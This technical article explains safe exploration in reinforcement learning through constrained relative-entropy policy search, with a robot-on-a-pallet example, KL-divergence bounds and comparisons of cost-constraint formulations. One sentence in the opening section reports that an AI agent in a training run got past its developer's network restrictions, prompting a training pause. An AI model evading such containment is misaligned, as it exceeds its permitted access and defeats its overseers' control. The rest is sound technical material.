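# Safe exploration with constrained relative-entropy policy search

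## Learning by trial and error, and why the trials can do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its behaviour to increase that reward. Some of these actions do damage. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering enough experience to learn from without causing such damage. One method for this is constrained relative-entropy policy search, or constrained REPS. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) introduced it on a search-and-rescue robot at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Each update raises expected reward while limiting how far the new behaviour may move from the behaviour that produced the data and how much unsafe behaviour it may produce.

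Harm from trials was an early concern in robotics, because a real trial takes human supervision, wears out parts and can break the robot. *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) describes two ways to explore cautiously: avoiding large changes in behaviour, or explicitly discouraging the robot from entering undesired situations. Constrained REPS does both. The problem also occurs outside robotics. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

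### A robot in front of a pallet

In the task that Pecka and colleagues set, a tracked robot has to cross a standard wooden pallet. The robot moves forward at a constant commanded speed and must learn how to tilt its front and rear pairs of flippers to climb.

The robot's state is what it senses at a given moment, which here is the pitch of its body and the height of the ground about 20 cm ahead. Its action is the pair of positions it commands for the flippers, and its reward is the distance it covers in 30 seconds. A policy is the rule, usually random, that an agent uses to choose an action in each state. A rollout is one complete trial of a controller, simulated or real.

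The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

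J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the randomness in the policy and in the world, where tracks can slip. With γ = 1 and the distance gained in each instant as the reward, the return of a pallet rollout is the distance covered in the 30 seconds.

The pallet task only roughly fits the definition of an MDP, which requires that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The state here includes pitch and terrain height, but what happens next also depends on speed and grip. This mismatch matters less for a method that scores whole rollouts.

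### Policy search, and where the randomness sits

Many reinforcement-learning methods first estimate how good every state is and then derive a policy from the estimates. Deisenroth and colleagues argue that this suits robots badly, because it requires data from all over the space of states and actions. Policy search instead fixes the form of the controller and looks directly for good values of its parameters. Pecka and colleagues use a controller that is linear in the two measurements, with three parameters for each pair of flippers, so a vector ω of six numbers determines the robot's behaviour.

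The search repeatedly generates rollouts, scores them, and changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rollouts have to differ, or there is nothing to compare. But Deisenroth and colleagues warn that too much variation is likely to damage the robot. Variation can be added in two main places, and the choice between them matters.

One way to explore is to add randomness to each action. At every time step, the controller computes a flipper position and adds a new random disturbance to it. This makes the controls jump, which can harm the robot. The robot's mechanics also smooth out much of the disturbance, so its effect is hard to measure, and the controller may be unable to reproduce the resulting motion without the noise.

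The other is in the parameters. At the start of each trial the learner draws one vector ω at random and then runs that controller, unchanged and without added noise, until the trial ends. The probability distribution from which it draws is the upper-level policy. Learning now means changing this distribution, and the quantity to maximise is the average

J(p) = Σ p(ω) R(ω)

where p(ω) is the probability of drawing ω and R(ω) is the expected return of the controller with those parameters. (For a continuous range of parameters, an integral replaces the sum.)

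Deisenroth and colleagues do not conclude that either disturbing each action or drawing whole parameter vectors is better overall. Methods that disturb each action can usually credit an action with only the reward that came after it, which makes the scores less noisy. In the researchers' experience, these methods also sometimes get stuck in poor local solutions less often. Drawing whole parameter vectors works best when there are few parameters. The upper-level policy is usually a Gaussian distribution, which for six parameters has six means and 21 variances and covariances to estimate. Beyond about 50 parameters, a full covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate from a reasonable number of trials, and a large neural network has far too many parameters for this approach.

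Drawing ω once per trial also helps with safety. The whole controller is fixed before the robot moves, so the learner can run it in a simulator first, as Pecka and colleagues do.

### Reward under a cost limit

J(π) does not distinguish a fast crossing that ends safely from one that ends with the robot on its back. Subtracting a penalty for each accident could fix this, but Pecka and colleagues object that the right size for the penalty is usually unclear, and that a separate measure of safety can be reused in other tasks.

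The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, keeps the two apart. It adds to the MDP a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d. In the notation of *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the tuple becomes (S, A, P, r, c, d, γ), and the problem is:

maximise J(π)  subject to  C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

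There can be several costs, each with its own limit. The *CRAX* definition requires the limits to hold from every starting state, while Kushwaha and colleagues average over starting states. The two definitions are equivalent for a robot that always starts in front of the same pallet.

The pallet task fits this form if a rollout incurs a cost of 1 when it first turns unsafe, for instance because the robot topples over or hits the ground hard, and no cost otherwise. With γ = 1, the expected cost is the expected share of unsafe rollouts, so d = 0.2 allows one rollout in five to be unsafe. Other costs, such as energy used or time spent in a forbidden area, can build up over a trial.

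Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot has only two controllers. The cautious one covers 2 metres and never topples. The fast one covers 3 metres on average but topples in half of its trials. If the upper-level policy draws the fast controller with probability p, the expected distance is 2 + p metres and the expected share of unsafe rollouts is 0.5p. A limit of 0.2 on that share allows p to be at most 0.4, which gives an expected distance of 2.4 metres. Always using the cautious controller gives only 2 metres, and always using the fast one breaks the limit, so the best policy under the constraint has to be random. This can happen in CMDPs generally.

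A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price. Write λ for the price of one unit of unsafe share, and maximise

(2 + p) − λ (0.5p − 0.2)

If λ is below 2, the fast controller's extra metre outweighs the penalty for its accidents, so the best choice is p = 1; if λ is above 2, the best choice is p = 0. At exactly λ = 2 the gain and the penalty cancel, every p scores 2.4, and the limit determines the choice, p = 0.4. This value of λ is also the rate at which relaxing the limit adds distance. Raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 lets p rise to 0.42 and adds 0.02 metres, which is 2 metres per unit of unsafe share. If the limit were 0.6, the fast controller would satisfy it without a penalty, and λ would be zero.

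So the penalty weight λ reappears, but the limit now determines it and nobody has to guess. Many algorithms find λ by raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Kushwaha and colleagues note that an agent can break the constraint during learning while λ is still too low.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

In the example, the distances and accident rates are given, but a real learner has to estimate them from rollouts. Its estimates are best for controllers similar to those it has already run, so an update that jumps to very different controllers relies on guesses about both their reward and their safety. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), the family of methods that includes the one by Pecka and colleagues, therefore limits the size of each update.

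It measures the step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution p from the distribution q that produced the data:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(ω) log( p(ω) / q(ω) )

Relative entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The policy-search literature also calls it information loss, because it grows as an update moves the policy away from the behavior measured in the old trials. Constrained REPS requires it to stay below a bound ε.

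Take the two controllers again, and let q draw each with probability 0.5. Suppose that an update raises the cautious controller to 0.8 and lowers the fast one to 0.2. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

A smaller step, to 0.6 and 0.4, has a divergence of only 0.020 nats, so moving three times as far makes the divergence nearly ten times as large. Dropping the fast controller gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and leaving q unchanged gives zero. Swapping p and q in the 0.8 example gives 0.223 instead of 0.193, so the order of the two distributions matters. If q assigns zero probability to a controller and p does not, the divergence is infinite, so no finite ε allows an update to introduce a controller that the old distribution excluded.

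However, the divergence does not measure danger, so a bound on the size of the step cannot replace a bound on unsafe behaviour. Moving to 0.8 for the fast controller gives a divergence of 0.193 nats, the same as moving to 0.8 for the cautious one, but the first step raises the unsafe share from 0.25 to 0.40, while the second lowers it to 0.10.

### What has to be safe: the result, each policy or each trial

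"Safe" learning can mean three different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The weakest aim is a safe final policy, one that meets the cost limit after training, whatever happened during it. This is enough for some purposes. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that an agent with a highly accurate simulator can fail there without hurting anyone, but that such simulators are rare for robots and self-driving cars. Much of the work on CMDPs has only this aim. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) describes several methods that reach a nearly acceptable policy after enough trials but violate the constraints along the way.

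A stronger aim is for every policy the agent uses to collect data to meet the cost limit, which is how *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) defines safe exploration. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) explains that this is harder to achieve because it restricts what the agent may try and also requires more accurate estimates.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), as in most work on CMDPs, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is at most the limit d, so individual trials can still be unsafe. If the limit is one unsafe rollout in five, a pallet policy exactly at the limit satisfies the constraint even though it topples the robot in two of every ten trials on average. A stricter aim is that no single rollout does harm. Yang and colleagues adopt this aim by requiring every state the agent visits, in every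 interaction, to satisfy the constraint.

Safe trials do not guarantee safe policies. If a simulator screens each controller and the robot runs only those that pass, every real trial can be safe even when the distribution that proposes the controllers is well over its limit. Accidents will return if the screening is removed.

Safe exploration means either that the policy is safe at every update or that each individual trial is safe, and testing only the finished policy is not enough to measure it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that existing benchmarks also report the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps the agent took.

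Both forms of safe exploration depend on assumptions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* acknowledges that an agent that finds out about danger only by failing must fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid. Yang and colleagues go further and call safe exploration almost impossible if the agent has no prior knowledge of its environment. That knowledge can come from a starting policy already known to be safe, or from a rough model of how the environment responds. Pecka and colleagues use a deliberately pessimistic simulator. Given such knowledge, can one update rule improve the reward, stay near its data and keep the trials safe?

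## Information loss: what the KL bound limits

*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) introduced REPS, which bounds information loss to stop a learner from drawing large conclusions from little data. The method addressed ordinary reinforcement learning, where accidents matter only if they lower the reward. Pecka and colleagues later added the safety constraint.

### Why a better policy should stay near its data

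The argument starts with the usual objective, the expected return J(π), which depends on the policy and the environment but not on the data the learner has collected. Maximising an estimate of J(π) therefore does not favour policies the learner has data about.

Improving a policy also discards experience, because avoiding past mistakes and repeating past successes means spending less time on much of what the old policy tried. *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, by van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, explains why this can be harmful. A learner stores its recent samples in memory, but what it learned from older samples remains only in the policy. In the paper's experiments, the learner kept just the latest 30 rollouts. An update that fits those 30 perfectly can erase what the policy learned from hundreds of earlier ones.

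Choosing by observed returns also favours options that got lucky. Suppose ten controllers all cover 2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres between trials, and the robot tries each one once. The best of the ten results will average about 2.8 metres, so the winner looks much better than it is. Options with few trials produce the most extreme averages, so they are the most likely to win by luck. Bad luck does more lasting harm, because the learner will run an overrated controller again and find out how well it really performs, but it may never return to a good controller that failed on its only trial. Peters and colleagues call this problem optimisation bias, after work by Mannor and colleagues in 2007, and describe how it removes states in which the agent happens to have tried only bad actions.

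"Relative Entropy Policy Search" concludes that each update should maximise expected reward while keeping the KL divergence from the observed data distribution below a set bound. The bound limits how much one update can change the policy in response to biased reward estimates. It also keeps some probability on poorly tested actions, so that later trials can correct errors in those estimates. The bound does not remove the bias itself, which would take more trials or a more cautious estimator.

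### From the natural gradient to a bound on KL

Earlier methods stayed near their data by taking small steps. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the return fastest, and the plain version measures the size of the change Δθ by its Euclidean length. That length depends on the parameters' units, so expressing one parameter in centimetres instead of metres changes the "fastest" direction even though the robot is the same.

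Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* measures the size of each step with the Fisher information matrix F(θ). This matrix describes how strongly a small change in the parameters alters the action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. The update then follows F⁻¹∇J rather than the plain gradient ∇J.

One of Kakade's examples has two states, i and j, and staying in j gives a higher reward. At first the agent spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. The plain gradient learns faster in states that the agent visits more often, so it makes the agent more likely to stay in i. The agent then visits j less, which slows learning there even more. The share of time in j fell from 0.2 to about 10⁻⁷ before the agent found the best policy. The natural gradient found it about ten million times sooner, although the plain gradient had raised the reward faster at the start. Kakade computed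 these gradients exactly, but an agent learning from samples would in practice have stopped visiting j altogether.

Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived such a measure from the distribution over paths, meaning whole sequences of states and actions. Peters and colleagues credit them with the insight behind REPS: the natural gradient's limit on step size is an approximation to a limit on KL divergence,

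KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F(θ) Δθ

In the two-controller example from the previous section, the approximation is accurate for small steps but too low for large ones. If θ is the probability of drawing the fast controller and starts at 0.5, then F = 4. For a move to 0.6, the approximate divergence is 0.020 nats, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. For a move to 0.8 the formula gives 0.18 instead of 0.193, and for a move to 1 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.693. Peters and colleagues therefore bound the KL divergence itself, which permits larger steps and lets the learner use data from another policy.

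### The update and its temperature

For a learner that draws one parameter vector ω per trial, the REPS problem is:

maximise Σ p(ω) R(ω)  subject to  KL(p‖q) ≤ ε  and  Σ p(ω) = 1

Here q is the old upper-level policy and p the new one. Give the first constraint the multiplier η, the temperature, and the second the multiplier ν. The Lagrangian is

L = Σ p(ω) R(ω) + η ( ε − Σ p(ω) log( p(ω)/q(ω) ) ) + ν ( 1 − Σ p(ω) )

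Setting its derivative with respect to each p(ω) to zero gives

R(ω) − η log( p(ω)/q(ω) ) − η − ν = 0

The last two terms are the same for every ω, so they only fix the overall scale, which the probabilities' sum of 1 determines. Solving for p(ω) gives

p(ω) = q(ω) exp( R(ω)/η ) / Z,  where Z = Σ q(ω) exp( R(ω)/η )

The new distribution is the old one reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This stationary point is the maximum because the objective is linear in p and the KL constraint is convex. If η is positive, every controller that had some probability before the update still has some after it.

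In the two-controller example, the expected distances are 2 and 3 metres and the starting probabilities are equal. The update multiplies the odds of the fast controller by exp(1/η), where η is the temperature. With ε = 0.020 nats, η is about 2.5 and the fast controller's probability rises to 0.6. With ε = 0.193, η is about 0.72 and the probability rises to 0.8. Once ε reaches 0.693, the bound no longer restricts the update, and the learner always picks the fast controller. A convex minimisation finds η for a given ε, so it doesn't have to be set by hand.

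Measuring the distances in centimetres would multiply η by 100 and leave the new probabilities unchanged. Van Hoof and colleagues consider this an advantage over similar methods in which the user chooses the temperature and a schedule for lowering it. But the reward in this example is distance alone, so the 0.193-nat update also causes the rise in accidents described earlier.

### When rewards arrive later

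Peters and colleagues first derived the update for agents that choose an action at every step. In that setting, the learner reweights pairs of states and actions, but it cannot do so freely, because to spend more time on top of the pallet it must also take the actions that lead there.

Write μ(s) for the share of time that the new policy π spends in state s, so that the new distribution over pairs is p(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s). The learner maximises the average reward per step, Σ p(s, a) r(s, a), subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ ε and to one further condition for every state s′:

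Σ μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) = μ(s′)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. The left side is the rate at which the agent arrives in s′, and the right side is the share of time it spends there. In a steady state the two must be equal. Each of these conditions gets its own multiplier, V(s′), and the same differentiation as before now yields

p(s, a) ∝ q(s, a) exp( B(s, a)/η )

B(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

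where the sum in B runs over the possible next states s′. Dividing p(s, a) by its sum over the actions available in s gives the new policy.

V in effect measures how good it is to be in each state. The Bellman error B of an action is its immediate reward plus V of the state it leads to, minus V of the state it started from. A flipper movement that gains no distance now but brings the robot into a good position can therefore receive a high weight. Without the KL bound, the same calculation gives the classical Bellman equation of optimal control, in which V is the value function. In REPS, V arises from the requirement that visits to states be consistent with each other, rather than being added separately.

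Continuous states would require infinitely many conditions, so Peters and colleagues match only the averages of chosen state features, and V becomes a weighted sum of those features. The result depends heavily on which features are chosen. The learner also usually does not know P, so the 2010 algorithm approximates the average over possible next states with the next state it observed. Van Hoof and colleagues point out that this works well only in deterministic environments. When tracks can slip, the algorithm credits an action for good luck that happened to follow it.

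### Choosing ε

Peters and colleagues leave the choice of ε to the user. They say the right value depends on the problem and the number of samples, and warn that very large values can destroy the policy. In *Hierarchical Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2016), Daniel, Neumann and colleagues show on a simple two-dimensional problem that the policy takes too long to converge when ε is too small, and that when ε is too large it jumps to the best samples it has seen, stops exploring and misses the optimum.

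Sample size matters because the bound guarantees only a fraction of the effective samples. If the data consist of N equally weighted samples, the effective number after reweighting is at least N·exp(−ε), where the effective number is the exponential of the weights' entropy. Van Hoof and colleagues used ε = 0.8 when a real robot arm learned to swing up a pendulum from camera images, and five of their six runs succeeded. That value keeps at least about 45 effective samples out of every 100. This may be plenty for adjusting a few parameters, but with only ten trials the same ε could leave the update based on an effective four or five.

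### The experiments of 2010

Peters and colleagues first tested REPS on three small problems whose best policy is obvious to a human. In the first, an agent moves between two states and gets more reward by staying in the second state. The second problem is a chain of five states. One action always gives a reward of 2 and returns the agent to the start, while the other gives nothing until the agent reaches the far end, where it gives 10. The third problem joins two such chains at the start, one ending in a reward of 10 and the other in a reward of 5. The researchers designed this third problem to be hard for methods that improve in small steps.

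The researchers compared REPS with the plain and the natural policy gradient, starting all three from the same random policies and averaging 150 learning runs. The natural gradient beat the plain one, and REPS outperformed both, even though the researchers had tuned the gradient methods' settings for maximum performance. REPS also learned faster than SARSA, a standard method based on estimated values, on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

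The last test was simulated robot table tennis. The robot had a large set of ready-made strokes, and REPS improved the network that selects and blends them. Each successful hit earned a reward of 1. When the initial policy hit about 24% of the balls, learning could stall early at about 39%. With a better initial policy, the hit rate reached up to about 59%.

The results on the small problems support the claim that the exact KL-bounded update can learn faster than gradient steps. The table-tennis result is weaker evidence for the original motivation, because REPS still converged prematurely, one of the failures the bound was meant to prevent. The result also shows how much REPS depends on where it starts. None of these experiments measured damage or counted unsafe trials.

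### Tasks that vary from trial to trial

The pallet's height may change from one trial to the next. Contextual REPS therefore makes the upper-level policy depend on a context s, here that height, which the robot observes before it draws ω.

This creates a new way to cheat. Trials on low pallets earn more distance whatever the controller does, so plain reweighting by reward would favour those trials and treat the ease of the task as skill. The learner does not choose which pallet it meets. Daniel and colleagues therefore require the average features of the contexts under the new distribution to match the averages in the data. The solution has a familiar form:

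p(s, ω) ∝ q(s, ω) exp( ( R(s, ω) − V(s) )/η )

V(s) is again the multiplier of the added condition and acts as a baseline for each context. A crossing of 1.5 metres on a high pallet can now get a larger weight than one of 2 metres on a low pallet. The formula has no next state because the whole rollout counts as a single decision.

In 2013, Kupcsik and colleagues developed a model-based version called GPREPS. According to Van Hoof and colleagues, it uses Gaussian processes, a regression method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to learn a simulator that predicts the outcomes of new rollouts. The learner can then evaluate many controllers without running each one on the robot. Simulated trials cause no wear, but any errors in the simulator carry over into the update.

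### Which distribution the bound covers

Many later methods also limit an update by KL divergence, but they apply it to different distributions. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, bounds the average divergence between the old and new action probabilities. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, use an average bound on actions too, and take the states from stored experience. REPS bounds the joint distribution over states and actions. The chain rule for KL divergence shows the difference:

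KL( p(s, a) ‖ q(s, a) ) = KL( μₚ ‖ μ_q ) + Σ μₚ(s) KL( πₚ(·|s) ‖ π_q(·|s) )

The first term on the right measures the change in which states the agent visits, and the second measures the average change in its actions. Neither term can be negative, so the joint bound also limits the average change in actions. A bound on actions alone does not limit the first term in the same way.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An agent moves between two rooms, A and B, and at each step leaves its current room with probability 0.01, so it spends half of its time in each. A new policy leaves A with probability 0.04 and is otherwise the same. The average change in actions is only about 0.005 nats, but the agent now spends 80% of its time in B, and the change in visited states comes to 0.193 nats. If B is the dangerous room, a bound on actions hardly registers the change that matters. (TRPO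 averages over the old policy's states and takes the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives about 0.008 nats.)

Van Hoof and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison by Lioutikov and colleagues in which the joint bound outperformed the bound on actions for relatively large steps. However, the joint bound requires the learner to estimate V and keep the state visits consistent, which an average over actions does not.

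This issue does not arise when the learner draws ω once per trial. The old and new upper-level policies use the same controllers in the same world and differ only in how often they draw each controller. So the distributions of anything the rollouts produce, including whether they end safely, cannot diverge more than the distributions over ω do.

### A moving anchor and a fixed one

REPS measures the KL divergence of each policy update relative to the distribution of the data used for that update. The robot then collects new data, which becomes the reference for the next update. Many small updates can therefore add up to a large change from the initial policy.

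If the two controllers again start at equal probability and ε = 0.02, the first update raises the fast controller's probability to about 0.60, the second to 0.70 and the third to 0.79. After eight updates it is 1, and the unsafe share has doubled from 0.25 to 0.50. Every update satisfied its bound, but the divergence of the final distribution from the first is 0.693 nats, more than four times the 0.16-nat sum of the eight bounds. For small steps, KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so the sum of the bounds on single steps does not limit the total divergence.

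Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a related problem when fitting Gaussian policies. A KL bound on each update only delays the policy's collapse onto the best actions seen so far, because each update still removes some of its randomness. They updated the mean and the covariance separately, each with its own bound, which let the policy widen again when good samples lay far from its mean.

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often use a KL term with a fixed anchor. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the reference policy π_ref, and maximise

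E[ r ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The best policy again has an exponential form, π_ref reweighted by exp(r/β). But the reference stays fixed, so the KL penalty measures total drift since the start of training. A fixed penalty weight β discourages drift but does not cap it at a chosen value. At the optimum, the penalty cannot exceed the reward gained by leaving the reference, so the divergence is at most that gain divided by β. A hard bound on KL(π‖π_ref) would cap total drift directly.

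Language-model training also uses moving anchors. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on how far an update moves the model from the policy that generated the latest responses. Such a limit keeps the data relevant to the update but does not keep the model near its original behaviour, so a training run can also need a term that penalises distance from the original model.

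### A small step towards a disaster

Suppose that one rollout in a million wrecks the robot under the old distribution, and one in a hundred does under the new one. The risk has risen ten-thousandfold. If nothing else changes, apart from the small drop in the probability of all other outcomes, the information loss is

0.01 log( 0.01/0.000001 ) + 0.99 log( 0.99/0.999999 ) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

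Raising the probability of disaster from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.082 nats, about the same as moving one of two equally likely controllers from 0.5 to 0.7, which may be harmless. The divergence is small because the logarithm turns the factor of 10,000 into 9.2, which is then weighted by the new probability, 0.01. An ε of 0.8 would let the probability of disaster rise from one in a million to almost 8%. Reversing the order of the two distributions, as TRPO does, reduces the divergence for the rise to 1% to about 0.010 nats.

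These figures describe the worst change that the bound permits, which a particular update may not be able to produce. Suppose the upper-level policy is a Gaussian over a single parameter, and the robot breaks only when that parameter lies far out in one tail. Using 0.082 nats to shift the mean towards that tail raises the risk from one in a million to about seven in a million. Using the same amount to widen the distribution raises it to about 130 in a million. The shape of the policy gives some protection here, but only because the example assumes that the danger lies far out in one tail.

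Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, make the general criticism that KL controls only an average and does not directly prevent rare, very large ratios of new to old probability. They are concerned with unstable training and propose constraining the overlap between the two distributions instead. That measure would not detect the disaster in the example either, because the overlap stays above 0.995 (1 means identical distributions), while the harmless move from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers it to 0.979.

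Another option is to limit the ratio itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning, removes the incentive to push the ratio for a sampled word fragment, or token, beyond a set range. Qi and colleagues argue that this restricts rare tokens too much, because raising one from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ triggers the limit even though it moves very little probability. That complaint is sensible for ordinary words, but if the rare event is a wrecked robot, a hundredfold increase in its probability matters a great deal. PPO also checks the ratio only for what it has sampled, and a learner with a few hundred rollouts would almost certainly never have seen a one-in-a-million event.

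Choosing a smaller ε is not a practical solution either. By Pinsker's inequality, an update with information loss ε changes the probability of any event by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, an unsafe share of 0.25 can rise to at most 0.35, which is a useful limit when accidents are common. But to guarantee that a one-in-a-million risk does not double, ε would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. An update that small could move a controller's probability from 0.5 to only about 0.5004, so the robot would learn almost nothing. A learner that must keep a particular kind of accident rare therefore needs a separate limit on that accident's probability.

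## The safety level: what a threshold does and does not promise

Constrained REPS limits the expected share of unsafe rollouts. If U(ω) is the probability that a rollout of controller ω is unsafe, the upper-level policy p has to satisfy

Σ p(ω) U(ω) ≤ δ

Pecka and colleagues generally set the safety level, 1 − δ, to 0.8, so on average at most one rollout in five may be unsafe. With about 150 rollouts per update, an upper-level policy exactly at the limit would produce about 30 unsafe ones, though chance alone could make it anywhere from 20 to 40. Learning took 10 to 30 updates, which at that rate means 300 to 900 unsafe rollouts. No robot would survive that many falls and hard impacts, but the researchers ran these rollouts in a simulator.

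### The forms a limit can take

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety requirement, some of which restrict an average and others every outcome. The table gives the main forms and adds a limit on tail risk, the cost of the worst rollouts. In the table, c_t is the cost at step t, C is the total undiscounted cost of a rollout, and b is a limit on the cost of a single step.

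| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d | The average cost of a rollout is at most d |
| Probability of an unsafe rollout | P(some state is unsafe) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of rollouts includes an accident |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ b for every t | The average cost at any given step is at most b |
| Tail risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst share α of rollouts costs at most d on average |
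| Almost-sure total cost | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | No rollout costs more than d |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | P(c_t ≤ b) = 1 for every t | No single step costs more than b |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. With α = 0.05, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of rollouts.

A limit on expected total cost is the most common choice, and Kushwaha and colleagues still assumed it by default in their 2026 survey. It rarely comes with a guarantee of safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn under this limit by acting in the environment, and only one has such a guarantee. Seven of the eight they list for a limit that must hold almost surely at each step, with a fixed threshold, guarantee safety during training.

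### Which limits imply which

For the same d, the limits on total cost form a chain:

P(C ≤ d) = 1  ⇒  CVaR_α(C) ≤ d  ⇒  E[C] ≤ d

The almost-sure limit implies the tail limit, because if no rollout has a cost above d, the average over the worst rollouts cannot exceed d. The tail limit implies the expected limit, because the average over all rollouts is no higher than the average over the worst. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a policy might have a cost of 10 in one rollout out of ten and zero in the rest. Its average cost is then 1, the average over its worst fifth of rollouts is 5, and its highest cost is 10. With d = 2, it satisfies only the expected limit. With d = 5, it also satisfies the tail limit for α = 0.2, but not the almost-sure limit.

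If every unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every safe state has a cost of 0, the expected cost E[C] is the expected number of unsafe states in a rollout. This is never smaller than the probability of visiting at least one unsafe state, so an expected cost of at most δ guarantees that the probability of an accident is also at most δ. The constraint can be much stricter than necessary, though. A robot that topples in 1% of rollouts and then lies on its side for 200 steps has an accident probability of 0.01 but an expected cost of 2.

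If the first unsafe state in a rollout has a cost of 1 and later ones have none, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of an accident. This is no longer true with discounting. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the cost, so a limit of 0.2 on the expected discounted cost would allow such accidents in more than half of all rollouts.

A limit on the average at each step can also allow accidents in most rollouts. Suppose that a rollout has 300 steps and the chance of an accident is 1% at every step. If the steps are independent, about 95% of rollouts include an accident. If the accidents at every step occur in the same rollouts, only 1% of rollouts include one. Both cases satisfy the step limit b = 0.01, but only the second keeps the unsafe share at 0.01. An unsafe share of at most 0.01, however, guarantees that the chance of an accident at each step is at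 most 0.01.

Almost-sure limits on the total and on each step protect against different kinds of damage. A single torque spike can strip a gear even when the total load is small, and many small loads can together wear out a motor. Wachi and colleagues connect the two by setting each step's limit to what is left of the total budget. A rollout stays within its total budget exactly when every step stays within this changing limit, so an agent that tracks the remainder can enforce the total step by step.

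When the limit on total cost is zero, the expected, tail and almost-sure forms become the same requirement, because non-negative costs can average zero only if a rollout has zero cost with probability one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the only sensible limit when any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. They accept positive limits for costs such as battery use, but object to the common benchmark limit of 25 as a model of safety-critical tasks because it permits some failure.

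This is a reasonable demand for a finished policy, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where accidents do no harm. The demand is harder to meet during exploration. A Gaussian upper-level policy gives some probability to every region of the parameter space, so δ = 0 cannot be achieved if any region contains unsafe controllers.

### Rare but expensive accidents

Yang (2023) objects in the dissertation *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost ignores how the cost is spread across rollouts. For example, one policy might have a cost of 20 in every rollout, and another might have a cost of 400 in 5% of rollouts and zero in the rest. Both average 20 and satisfy a limit of 25, but the worst 5% of rollouts average 20 for the first policy and 400 for the second.

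Yang argues that lowering the limit on the average does not solve this, because the worst cases can still have very high costs and it is hard to know how far to lower the limit. This is only partly right, because when costs are non-negative, a low enough limit on the average also limits the average of the worst cases. The worst share α of rollouts cannot have a higher total cost than all rollouts together, so E[C] ≤ αd guarantees CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. For example, keeping the overall average to at most 5 keeps the average of the worst 5% to at most 100. However, this limit rules out the steady policy, whose cost never exceeds 20, and still allows a policy with a cost of 400 in 1.25% of rollouts and zero in the rest.

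Limiting CVaR directly avoids this, but the learner has to estimate the distribution of costs, not only the mean. Yang tried a Gaussian approximation, which was simple but could underestimate the cost, and quantile estimation, which led to more conservative behaviour. Both controlled risk better than methods based on the average.

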